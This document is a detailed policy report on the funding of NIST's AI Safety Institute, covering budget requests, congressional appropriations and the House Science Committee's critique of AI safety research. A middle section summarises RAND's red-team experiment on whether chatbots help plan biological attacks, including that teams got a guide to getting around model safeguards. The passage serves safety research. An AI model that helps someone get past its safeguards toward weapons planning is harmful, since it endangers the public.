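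NIST counted only benchmarks that it would evaluate on newly developed testbeds. If the increase pays for those testbeds, the count without it has to be zero, however much AI work NIST does with its existing $35 million. The measure also doesn't show whether the benchmarks are any good. NIST could evaluate all 12 in 2029 and find that none of them predicts how a model behaves in real use, a useful finding that Congress could not learn from the count.

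NIST cited economic studies that found an average return of $47 for every dollar spent on its research, presumably as a reason to trust it with a new subject. But NIST did not calculate a return for AI, and a high average for past research doesn't show that a new programme will do as well.

More than 80 organizations, companies and universities supported the request anyway in an April 2024 letter, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of its organizers. The other organizers included the software industry's trade group BSA and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. An advantage of basing the case on a lack of measurement is that a software company and a group worried about catastrophes can both want better tests, even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

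The request's weak point was its funding source. NIST planned to pay for its new investments with $394.8 million saved by ending one-time projects that members of Congress had chosen for outside organizations. Members would have had to give up those projects to fund the AI request this way.

### How much was for the institute

It is unclear how much of this request was for the institute. On the day the budget came out, the Department of Commerce announced in *President Biden's Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Would Strengthen Commerce Department's Mission* that the institute "would receive $50 million". That is more than the entire $47.7 million AI increase in NIST's submission, which also had to cover the wider research programme. NIST didn't divide the increase between the two.

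Other statements from the department add to the confusion by giving different figures. The Department of Commerce's *FY 2025 Budget in Brief* (2024) puts AI spending across the department at $65 million. Two months later, Raimondo asked a Senate subcommittee for "an additional $62.1 million" (*Statement of Gina M. Raimondo*, 2024).

| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, budget submission | $47.7 million increase | The institute and NIST's other AI work |
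| Department of Commerce, budget announcement | $50 million | The institute |
| Locascio, House testimony | $50.0 million | The goals of the executive order and the institute |
| Raimondo, Senate testimony | $62.1 million increase | AI work across Commerce |
| Department of Commerce, Budget in Brief | $65 million | AI work across Commerce |

Locascio's $50 million is $2.3 million above NIST's figure, and the department's $65 million is $2.9 million above Raimondo's. Both smaller figures are increases, so the larger ones may include a little existing money. That would explain the gaps, but none of the officials said so.

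In the budget announcement, the department-wide total also includes $8.8 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which was working on the mandatory reports from AI developers, and $3 million for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which wanted an AI policy lab. With the $50 million, these add up to $61.8 million. Some of the remaining $3.2 million was probably for a chief AI officer at the department, which the executive order required.

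The $47.7 million figure is more reliable, because NIST broke it down by job and type of spending. The institute would have received part of it, but the public documents don't establish how much. The department's press office most likely used the institute's name for all of NIST's new AI work. The "$50 million requested" is therefore not directly comparable with the $10 million or so that the institute later had each year, because the request covered a broad programme and the institute was one office inside it.

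### Too few people and leaking roofs

An obvious objection was that NIST could hardly manage its existing work. In March 2024, the Washington Post ran an article headlined "This agency is tasked with keeping AI safe. Its offices are crumbling". NIST and Commerce didn't dispute the problem and used it to ask for more money.

The department reported that about 63 percent of NIST's research facilities were in poor or critical condition, and that the failing buildings wasted an estimated $242 million of labor a year. Raimondo told the senators that these buildings increased researchers' downtime by 30 to 40 percent. Locascio said that roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars. A radiation calibration service in Gaithersburg, Maryland, had stopped because its building couldn't keep conditions stable, and power failures and spikes damaged equipment in an electronics laboratory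 in Boulder, Colorado. She told the committee that the state of the buildings was hindering NIST's ability to take on new responsibilities, including AI.

The evidence about NIST's buildings is far better than anything in the AI request. For the buildings, NIST could cite documented damage, an annual cost and an independent National Academies study. NIST's *FY 2025* quotes the study's finding of "substantive delays in key technology and national security work". For AI, officials cited a gap in the science and a danger they did not quantify.

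But the damage was mainly a problem for other parts of NIST, because testing a language model requires computers, electricity and skilled people, not laboratory instruments such as microscopes. Of the $311.5 million that NIST requested for buildings, $178.3 million was for the Radiation Physics building, where NIST checks the accuracy of radiation doses in mammograms. The remaining $133.2 million would cover safety work, repairs, maintenance and the modernization of computer networks, which was the part most relevant to AI.

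That sum was also small compared with NIST's backlog of deferred maintenance. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a presentation by the acting head of the agency's program office, put the backlog at over $1 billion and listed $54.6 million of recurring annual costs in the 2024 maintenance budget. If these costs stayed the same, the request would leave about $79 million a year for everything else. NIST would need at least 12 years to clear the backlog, even if nothing else needed repair.

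The shortage of people was more directly relevant to the institute. The highest annual salary in the AI request was $163,796, far below what leading AI companies pay experienced researchers, though NIST could offer public service and access to unusual problems. The department's response included opening an office in the San Francisco area to recruit there. It also relied on the consortium and on the 44 new positions and outside research in the budget request.

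Those last two parts depended on Congress. Meanwhile, Szakal explained in June 2024 that NIST planned to launch the institute with up to $10 million from its existing research funds. This would take money from other NIST work just after the research budget had fallen from $890.5 million to $857.2 million.

Supporters of the institute sometimes made NIST's budget cut sound worse than it was. In a letter to Senate appropriators, a coalition led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) complained of a cut of more than 10 percent in fiscal 2024. NIST's total budget did fall by that much, from $1,627.3 million to $1,460 million, but over half of the drop was in projects for outside organizations. Without those projects, the budget fell about 6 percent, from $1,232.5 million to $1,157 million. That was still a serious loss for an agency with leaking roofs and a new institute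 to staff.

### Money from outside the annual bill

In July 2024 the institute was awarded $10 million from another source, the Technology Modernization Fund (ExecutiveGov, 2024). Congress created the fund in 2017 to help agencies replace outdated computer systems, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. The money was part of a $13.8 million award to the Energy and Commerce departments, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The other $3.8 million was for an Energy Department system that handles data in radiological emergencies.

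The institute would use its share to set up a central resource for testing AI that federal agencies want to use. According to CDO Magazine's *US Commerce Department to Receive $10 Mn from TMF* (2024), the award was made because the government had no standard process for evaluating AI systems before deploying them.

This argument again rested on the lack of shared ways to test AI, but it was more specific about who needed them, namely government agencies. Suppose three agencies each want a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. Without a shared method, each has to invent its own tests, and one may buy a product that another has already found unreliable. A central office could test the product once and give all three the results. Someone who thinks AI will never help anyone build a weapon could still accept this argument, because a chatbot that gives people wrong answers about their benefits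 is also harmful.

The fund was less careful in its claim about savings, saying it expected the project to save the government "billions of dollars", according to MeriTalk. Even $2 billion would be a return of 200 to one on the award, over four times the average that NIST claimed for its own research. The government would have to avoid many tests and failed purchases to save that much.

Locascio said the money would "build the foundation" of the institute and speed up its work on testing. It matched the amount NIST planned to move from its research funds that year, and the institute did not have to wait for an annual spending bill to get it. But it was a one-time award for a particular project, and only about a fifth of the $47.7 million increase NIST had requested. In May 2025, the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which included the AI company Anthropic, was still asking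 the Senate for that $47.7 million.

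## The House Science Committee's objections to the evidence and the research awards

The Commerce Department's best argument for the institute was that nobody yet knew how to test advanced AI properly. About three months before the department put this argument in a budget request, six members of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology made the same observation and warned that, because the field was so immature, NIST should be careful about whose research it funded.

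The committee oversees NIST and writes the laws that set its duties, though other committees decide how much money the agency gets. Its members pointed out that they had "long supported" NIST's work on trustworthy AI, including through the 2020 act that gave the agency its AI duties.

### The letter of 14 December 2023

Six members of the committee, three Republicans and three Democrats, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They were the chairs and ranking members of the full committee and two of its subcommittees. A ranking member is the minority party's most senior member on a committee or subcommittee.

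| | Republican chairman | Democratic ranking member |
|---|---|---|
| Full committee | Frank Lucas, Oklahoma | Zoe Lofgren, California |
| Research and Technology | Mike Collins, Georgia | Haley Stevens, Michigan |
| Investigations and Oversight | Jay Obernolte, California | Valerie Foushee, North Carolina |

The members praised the executive order and applauded NIST's "important efforts" on trustworthy AI, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*. But they complained that much AI safety research was poor and that NIST seemed to be planning to fund some of it without an open competition.

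Either of these complaints could be right without the other. NIST could hold a fair competition and still fund bad research if all the applicants used bad methods. It could also fund an excellent laboratory without asking anyone else to apply.

The members asked NIST for a briefing on how it would choose funding recipients and use the money, and they expected it to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as anyone else with federal research funding. They didn't ask NIST to close the institute or to stop funding outside researchers.

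They also worried about speed. Developing good tests for successive generations of language models "could itself take years", they wrote in a passage quoted by Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, even before considering how different industries would use the models. NIST was already 45 days into the executive order's 270-day deadline. The order required less than a complete set of tests, but such a short deadline encourages an agency to use whatever methods and researchers are available.

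### Six charges against the research

The members' charges against AI safety research amount to roughly this:

| Charge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Self-referential findings | Researchers rely on one another's work and don't revise it after criticism from outside experts |
| Speculation | They claim large risks or benefits without evidence |
| Irreproducibility | Other people can't repeat the work and get the same result |
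| Secrecy | They withhold the models, data or methods behind a claim |
| Invalid measures | Their tests don't measure what they are supposed to measure |
| No peer review | Independent experts haven't checked the work before publication |

The charge about measures is probably the most important for an office that tests AI. For example, a researcher might conclude from a model's score of 90 percent on a multiple-choice biology exam that the model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The score may be accurate and easy to reproduce, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because laboratory work also requires equipment, practice and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, none of which the exam measures.

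The members also complained of "significant disagreement" over scope and definitions. One researcher may use "AI safety" to mean preventing a hiring program from discriminating, while another may use it to mean preventing human extinction. This was a practical problem for NIST because the two would want the institute to spend its money on very different things.

The committee's letter objected to speculation about AI's benefits as well as its risks, so it is hard to read simply as an attack on people who worry about catastrophes. The objection would also apply to a company that announces human-like intelligence on the basis of a few impressive demonstrations.

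The members cited several works in their footnotes. Some of the charges fit these works well, but others don't.

### "Sparks" and sudden abilities

One of the cited works was *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. They tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects. They concluded that it could reasonably be considered an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's.

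Several of the members' criticisms apply to this paper. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. The public could not use the version that the researchers had tested, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments exactly, and even the researchers didn't know everything in its training data. The researchers also admitted that their approach was subjective and informal.

The footnotes also cite *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University. Other researchers had claimed that language models suddenly gain "emergent" abilities once they become large enough. The Stanford researchers argued that many of these jumps came from the way people scored the answers. Their paper does not refute the Microsoft paper, which is about a different subject.

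Their argument works like this. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then *p*<sup>10</sup>. If the scorer gives no credit for a partly correct answer, steady improvement looks like a sudden leap:

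| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model eliminates three errors per answer, but its score rises by only about 11 percentage points. Between 90 and 99 percent, it eliminates less than one error, but its score rises by 55 points. Someone who looked only at the last column might think the model had suddenly learned to do the task.

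The researchers checked this in three ways. They rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family with a measure that gave partial credit, and the sudden jumps mostly became smooth curves. They found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, both of which can make gradual progress look like a jump. They also made image-processing models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing suitable measures.

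None of this shows that GPT-4 lacked the abilities Microsoft reported. The Microsoft researchers described what one model could do, while the Stanford researchers studied how abilities change as models grow. The model in the bottom row of the table answers 90 percent of the questions correctly, whether that ability developed gradually or suddenly as models grew. Schaeffer and his co-authors also said explicitly that they weren't claiming emergent abilities are impossible.

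The paper supports the charge about invalid measures, because it shows how a scoring method can create a misleading result. But it counts somewhat against the charge that researchers only listen to one another, because in it AI researchers publicly challenged a popular claim in their own field. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, gave the paper an outstanding-paper award the same week the members wrote to NIST.

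### One sentence about extinction

The members also cited the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The one-sentence statement calls for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Hundreds of people signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

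The statement gives no probability or date for extinction, no account of how it might happen and no evidence that it will. The members were right if they meant that it doesn't support its claim. But it is a declaration of opinion, much like a petition, so it makes little sense to object that nobody can reproduce it.

The statement has some value as evidence because it shows that many people who knew a lot about AI took the risk seriously. That is a reason to investigate the risk, but a poor basis for deciding what a testing office should do or how much it should cost. The company leaders who signed also had an interest in people thinking their products were powerful.

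### RAND's preliminary report on biological attacks

The most important footnote cites a report from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that has advised the US government for decades. Committee members called the report a worrying example of research without academic peer review.

RAND's researchers had a plausible reason for concern. Some earlier biological attacks failed because the attackers didn't know enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried to use botulinum toxin but did not understand the bacterium that makes it. A chatbot might provide this kind of missing knowledge. Defense also costs much more than attack. A university laboratory could recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine can cost over $1 billion to develop.

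*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023) presented its first findings in October, about two weeks before Biden signed the executive order. It reported that language models could produce concerning text about biological attacks but left open whether such text would make a real attack easier.

*Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), RAND's newsletter about the report, gave the danger more prominence. RAND wrote that attacks that had once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed with AI's help. But it also called the study "preliminary," so anyone who cited it as proof that chatbots were helping terrorists went well beyond its findings.

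The October report did not compare people who had a chatbot with similar people who didn't. Researchers need that comparison to measure a chatbot's effect, because even an alarming answer adds little if anyone can find the same information with a search engine.

### RAND's experiment

RAND published this comparison on 25 January 2024, exactly six weeks after the members wrote their letter. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams of researchers play the part of attackers and write detailed plans for a biological attack. The experiment worked as follows:

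1. The researchers wrote four scenarios. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilize a region, and a private military company.
2. They formed 12 main teams of three people. The suggested mix was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models.
3. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a first language model, and one had the internet and a second model. The researchers assigned the teams at random, so they could not give the chatbots to the teams they thought were best.
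4. Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios with a language model. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or AI, and the third knew a lot about language models but had no experience in biology or operations.
5. Every team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. All of them had a short guide to using an AI assistant, including ways to get around its safeguards.
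6. Four experts in biology and four in security judged each plan on a scale from 1, for a completely unworkable plan, to 9, for one with no visible flaws.

The judges scored biology and operations separately, and the researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with excellent biology and very poor logistics might score 9 and 1. The ordinary average of those scores is 5, but the geometric mean is only 3. The lower figure makes sense because an attacker has to get both parts right.

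The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a language model. The teams with models did slightly worse, according to DailyAI. No team came up with a workable plan. All the plans scored between "untenable" and "problematic", according to the report as quoted in the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*. The models produced some troubling answers, but these generally repeated information already easy to find online.

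This result was good news, but the experiment was so small that it could easily have missed a small or even fair-sized benefit from using a chatbot. Four of the 12 main teams had only the internet and eight had a model. In a simple statistical test of those two groups, their average scores would have to differ by about 1.4 times the typical spread between teams for the difference to count as significant. Mouton and colleagues said that differences between the teams' members probably mattered much more than access to a model, and they wanted more teams in future experiments.

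The experiment also covered only planning. Nobody had to obtain a pathogen or keep it alive, so it couldn't show whether a chatbot would help with practical laboratory problems. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that RAND had nevertheless announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. He was right that this might overstate the results. The researchers had tested two models from the summer of 2023 and hadn't measured how far these were from being useful to an attacker. Two other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey (2025), argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that newer models could already guide motivated users.

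### How well the charges fit RAND

The members' criticism of the October report was fair but incomplete. The report was preliminary, its central claim about risk was untested, and academic reviewers hadn't checked it. But the report itself had stated the main limitation, and the researchers already had a much better experiment under way. They then published a result that weakened the case for alarm.

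The researchers also agreed with the committee about the state of the field. In their January report, they complained of a lack of established methods for assessing risk and said their research would help provide the "quantitative metrics, test methods, and accountability tools" that the committee had called for. The committee members' letter did not influence the experiment's design, since the work began before they wrote it.

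The forum post's author had shared earlier claims about the danger in a newsletter for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The author publicized the new result partly to correct the impression those claims might have left. This is the kind of revision that the committee members said was often missing, though one post proves little about a whole field.

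Secrecy is a harder problem. RAND didn't name the two chatbots, and it withheld details that might help an attacker. This makes the experiment difficult to reproduce, but publishing the best attack plans so that other researchers could check the scores would be a bad idea. A possible compromise is to let a few trusted outsiders see the full material, though the experiment would still be less open to scrutiny than most science.

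Mouton and colleagues also disagreed with some advocates of standardized tests. They accepted that repeatable methods matter, but argued that a fixed set of tests can make a system look safe against expected attacks while it remains vulnerable to unexpected ones. Real attackers are creative, so testers must be too. NIST's usual work on shared methods favors standardized tests. An institute that tests AI needs both standardized and creative testing, and the members' letter gave NIST little help in deciding how much of each to do.

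### How NIST can support outside research

The members' second complaint was about extramural awards, in which a federal agency pays an outside organization to do research. NIST can work with outsiders in several ways, only some of which involve giving them public money.

| Arrangement | Does NIST provide money? | NIST's part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Yes | Limited. NIST pays for the project and checks on its progress |
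| Cooperative agreement | Yes | Substantial. NIST's staff take part in the research |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | No | NIST contributes people, equipment, facilities or know-how |

If a university wanted to develop a test for whether a model can write harmful software, NIST might pay for two researchers through a grant and read their reports. Under a cooperative agreement, NIST would also pay, but its scientists might help design the test and analyze the results. Under a CRADA, NIST could lend the university a scientist or a computer but could not give it money, though the university could give money to NIST.

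The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 distinguishes grants from cooperative agreements by whether the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. Congress created a separate legal basis for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) in 1986 to help federal laboratories share their technology. The institute's consortium used CRADAs, so its members did not receive research money simply for joining.

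An agency offering a grant or cooperative agreement normally publishes a notice of funding opportunity, which gives the amount of money available, the eligibility rules, the deadline and the criteria for judging applications. A university with no contacts at NIST can then compete with an organization that has advised the government for years. After the award, Congress and the losing applicants can compare the winner with those criteria.

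A notice doesn't guarantee a good choice, because officials can write criteria that suit an organization they already prefer. The 1977 act encourages competition for grants and cooperative agreements but doesn't require it in every case, so an award without competition can be legal. An agency might reasonably choose an organization directly if no other could do the work in time.

### What NIST had not announced

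The members had good reason to ask, and Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) gives the fullest account of why they were suspicious.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November | NIST personnel tell committee staff that the agency intends to make AI safety research grants to two outside groups |
| 17 November | NIST holds a public listening session on the institute and doesn't mention the planned grants |
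| 11 December | NIST briefs congressional staff and again doesn't mention them |
| 14 December | The six members write to Locascio |

Heather Vaughan, a spokeswoman for Lucas, gave this account. She said the staff had seen no sign of a competition, a public posting or a notice of funding opportunity for the two grants, and that their concern grew when NIST did not mention the plans at either later meeting.

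NIST had publicly invited organizations to join its consortium without pay, while the two grants would have given money to groups the public didn't know about. Openness would have been more useful for the grants than for the consortium.

The size of the consortium suggests that NIST could have found other applicants. NIST may have been in a hurry because of the 270-day deadline, or it may have thought that few organizations had the necessary experience, especially with biological risks. But an agency that has only one suitable candidate can say so publicly and explain why.

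The size of the grants and the source of their funding are not public, though NIST would presumably have had to use existing funds. The question became more important in March 2024, when NIST's budget request included money for AI grants.

### RAND and the executive order

NIST has never publicly named the two groups, and the members did not name them either. Politico reported that one was RAND, citing an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major technology company, both anonymous. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny it.

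The evidence that the grants were planned is better than the evidence about who would receive them. A named spokeswoman described the plan to give money to two groups. The claim that RAND was one of them comes from two anonymous people, one of whom worked for a company that could have an interest in who advises the government on AI. The letter's citation of RAND's report fits their account, though the members could have cited it simply because it was well known.

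RAND was a sensitive choice because its senior staff had reportedly given the White House extensive help with the executive order, though their exact contribution is disputed. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later raised the issue in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (2024). Cruz cited Politico's reporting that RAND personnel had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains NIST's main tasks. A RAND spokesperson had described the work more modestly as initial recommendations for some provisions.

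Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Alstott had made them in public, and the overlap shows that RAND and the White House wanted similar things but not who persuaded whom.

Advising the government is a proper role for a research organization, and it is most of what RAND does. Matheny had testified to the House Science Committee itself in June 2023, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. But if RAND helped to write NIST's tasks and NIST then paid RAND to work on them without considering anyone else, people would reasonably wonder whether RAND had helped to create its own contract. An open competition would give NIST an answer to this suspicion, though it wouldn't remove it completely.

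### The money behind RAND's work

RAND's funding increased the suspicion. In 2023, RAND received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of causes connected with effective altruism, and most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

Open Philanthropy's largest gift to RAND in 2023 was $10.5 million in October, the same month as the executive order and RAND's first report on biological attacks. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), Matheny could decide how to spend it. Cruz put the year's total at $16 million, which would mean that Open Philanthropy had given the other $5.5 million in April. In 2024 it gave another $2.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, again at Matheny's discretion (Open Philanthropy's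 *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024)).

Many effective altruists think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics told Politico that the movement exaggerates these risks and that its ties to leading AI companies might help those companies by holding back competitors or distracting regulators from harms that AI already causes. One unnamed source complained that people worried about existential risk had "no benchmarks" and didn't meet the standards of measurement science.

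Matheny was also one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the directors of the AI company Anthropic. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* reported in December 2023 that his term would end on the last day of the year. Cruz still described him as a member in September 2024, apparently by mistake.

Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND center on biological threats and new technologies, defended RAND to VentureBeat. He thought Politico had written about ordinary policy advice in "a conspiratorial tone". He said that neither he nor his center had been directly involved in the order, although their work might have influenced parts of it indirectly. As for the order's rules for protecting model weights (parameters), he pointed out that companies had made similar commitments to the White House months before his center published its report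 on the subject.

Nevo also offered an explanation for the number of effective altruists in AI security. Until recently they were among the few people working on it, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met some of them. This is plausible, and it partly explains why the members thought the research was self-referential. In a small field, the same people can easily end up funding, writing and praising the research, even if nobody intends that.

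These connections don't show that RAND's findings were wrong. A funder worried about AI catastrophes might have preferred a study showing that chatbots help terrorists, but RAND's January experiment didn't find that. The connections make independent review more valuable, because readers shouldn't have to trust everyone involved.

### NIST's answer

NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process to support cooperative research opportunities" and that it had made no decisions. Its spokesperson would not say whether NIST personnel had told committee staff about a partnership with RAND. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership.

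NIST's answer doesn't fully match Vaughan's account that NIST intended to fund two groups it had already chosen. NIST may have dropped the plan after the members objected, or its personnel may have described an early idea that the committee's staff mistook for a firm intention. The phrase "cooperative research opportunities" doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because it could refer to a cooperative agreement, which comes with money, or to a CRADA, which doesn't.

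Jennifer Huergo, another NIST spokesperson, told WIRED that the agency had received the letter and would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a copy of the article on AIPressRoom. Five days after the letter, NIST asked the public for advice on evaluating and red-teaming AI models. The request made NIST's work on standards more open but did not address who would get the grants. It probably wasn't a reply to the members, since NIST needed the advice for its tasks under the executive order.

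### No recorded outcome

The public record doesn't show whether NIST gave the members the briefing they requested, or whether it ever held the competition it was exploring. It also doesn't identify the second group or show whether either group received any money.

Cruz's letter is slight evidence that RAND had not received an award from NIST. He listed RAND's federal contracts on misinformation, including their contract numbers, and complained, among other things, that the Department of Homeland Security had awarded a contract in 2022 without competition. He had every reason to mention a NIST award if he had found one, but he did not. He did ask RAND to list all its federal AI grants since January 2021, so he may have suspected that there were others. RAND had until 27 September 2024 to reply, and no reply is on record.

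Cruz accused the Biden administration of using AI safety as an excuse to control speech, and called NIST's standards "woke". The House members, by contrast, had accepted that NIST should work on AI safety and wanted it to do the work carefully. Cruz's letter is the main later complaint about RAND's role, but it came from a Republican senator, so it isn't evidence that the House committee was still dissatisfied.

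The House members don't seem to have complained publicly about the awards again. According to Rep. Haley Stevens's office, three of the letter's six signers, Stevens, Obernolte and Lofgren, joined the request for an extra $10 million for the institute on 22 February 2024, ten weeks after the letter, despite their doubts about the research. Lieu, who had signed the statement on extinction, also joined the request. Some of the letter's signers later supported bills to give the institute a legal basis.

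## What Congress appropriated and how far doubts about evidence explain it

Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. That was the amount the institute's supporters had first asked for, but only about a fifth of the increase NIST wanted for AI in fiscal 2025.

The fact that AI's worst harms hadn't happened yet was probably not the main reason appropriators held back. Members of the House Science Committee had complained about the evidence, but the Appropriations Committees decide on the money, and their bills and reports mostly point to other causes.

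The table gives the main figures. A dash marks a gap in the figures, not a zero.

| Fiscal year | Money for | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Institute | None | None | None | Up to $10 million |
| 2024 | All of NIST | – | – | – | $1,460 million |
| 2025 | Institute | Part of a $47.7 million increase for AI | No amount in the NIST pages | Up to $47.7 million | Up to $10 million |
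| 2025 | All of NIST | $1,498.5 million | $1,415 million | $1,535 million | About $1,157 million |
| 2026 | Institute | – | – | – | Up to $10 million, out of at least $55 million for AI |
| 2026 | All of NIST | – | – | About $1,600 million | $1,847.1 million |
| 2027 | All of NIST | $853.9 million | None by 30 April 2026 | None by 30 April 2026 | None by 30 April 2026 |

### Fiscal 2024: the right number, but no new money

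The institute did not exist when the administration sent Congress its fiscal 2024 request or when the two committees wrote their first bills for that year. Its supporters therefore had to get funding for the institute into the final agreement, which the two chambers were still negotiating in January 2024.

On 5 January, two Republican senators, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell, asked the leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee to give NIST $10 million. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*, they argued that the United States needed NIST's research to keep a leading role in setting AI safety standards, and that these standards would shape competition in the market. They expected NIST to use the money to hire staff, speed up its work on test environments, pay for joint research and coordinate with companies.

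This was close to the Commerce Department's own case. The senators wrote about standards and leadership, and the passages Nextgov quotes contain no example of harm. Rounds signed even though he also said there was no national emergency on AI. He evidently saw no contradiction between rejecting Biden's use of emergency-era powers and funding an office that tests models with their makers' consent.

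Two days after the senators wrote, congressional leaders agreed on funding for the rest of the year. The final text of the spending bill came out on 3 March, five months into the fiscal year. MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill* called the cuts to the Commerce Department and NIST "relatively modest". NIST's cut was over 10 percent, counting the projects members had chosen for outside organizations.

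The explanatory statement allowed NIST to use up to $10 million to establish the institute. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the four senators praised "$10 million in initial funding" and left out "up to". In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, kept "up to" and called the money a "strong down payment" that would support Biden's executive order.

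Schumer's version was more accurate, because the statement set only a maximum. House members had asked in February for an extra $10 million. Instead, the statement let NIST take up to $10 million from a research budget that Congress was cutting.

Even if NIST spent the full $10 million on the institute, that would be only 0.7 percent of the agency's $1.46 billion. In a later budget request, NIST put pay and benefits at about $173,000 for each full-time post. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 58 people if the institute bought no computing and funded no outside research.

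In the institute's first year, its supporters justified it by harm that might happen. The four senators referred to "potential challenges and risks", and Schumer to "potential risks". Congress approved the amount the supporters had named.

### Two committees on the fiscal 2025 request

In July 2024 the House and Senate Appropriations Committees responded to NIST's request for more AI money and described the same work very differently.

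The House committee, which had a Republican majority, explained its bill in the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024). Its nine pages on NIST mention neither the institute nor the executive order, but they say a good deal about AI. The committee:

- supported AI research "within NIST's core mission objectives", and cited three provisions in existing statutes as the authority for it
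- encouraged NIST to continue evaluating, auditing and red-teaming AI in ways that improve cybersecurity and biosecurity
- encouraged research on detecting AI-generated audio
- encouraged NIST to make sure that its tools for screening synthetic genetic material, which guard against "potential misuse" of AI, cover pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

Much of this was the institute's job. Under these paragraphs, NIST could have paid for tests of biological and cyber risks by the institute without naming the institute.

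The House committee also allowed NIST to spend "up to the request" on research in critical and emerging technologies. That category normally includes AI, and if it did here, the committee was willing to let NIST spend as much on AI as NIST had requested. The committee's reasons were that NIST's work was essential to using these technologies responsibly and that China was redoubling its own efforts.

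The Senate Appropriations Committee, which had a Democratic majority, approved its bill on 25 July. In its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2025 Appropriations Bill* (2024), the committee wrote that the bill "fully funds the President's budget request" for the institute so that NIST could carry out its responsibilities under the "landmark" order.

"Fully funds" again referred to a maximum. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied for the money, reported that the bill would let NIST spend up to $47.7 million on expanding and running the institute. This was the entire increase NIST had requested for AI. NIST had wanted to split it between the institute and a wider research programme, but the Senate committee would apparently have let it spend the whole amount on the institute.

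The committee approved the bill by 26 votes to 3, according to O'Toole's *Senate Appropriations Committee Marks Up, Advances FY25 NSF Spending Bill*. The Space Foundation recorded that one of the committee's leaders listed "establishing a new AI Safety Institute" among the bill's key investments at the meeting. Jerry Moran of Kansas, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that the bill gave priority to AI and quantum research at NIST and the National Science Foundation. He seems to have preferred to talk about research, but he supported a bill that included the institute.

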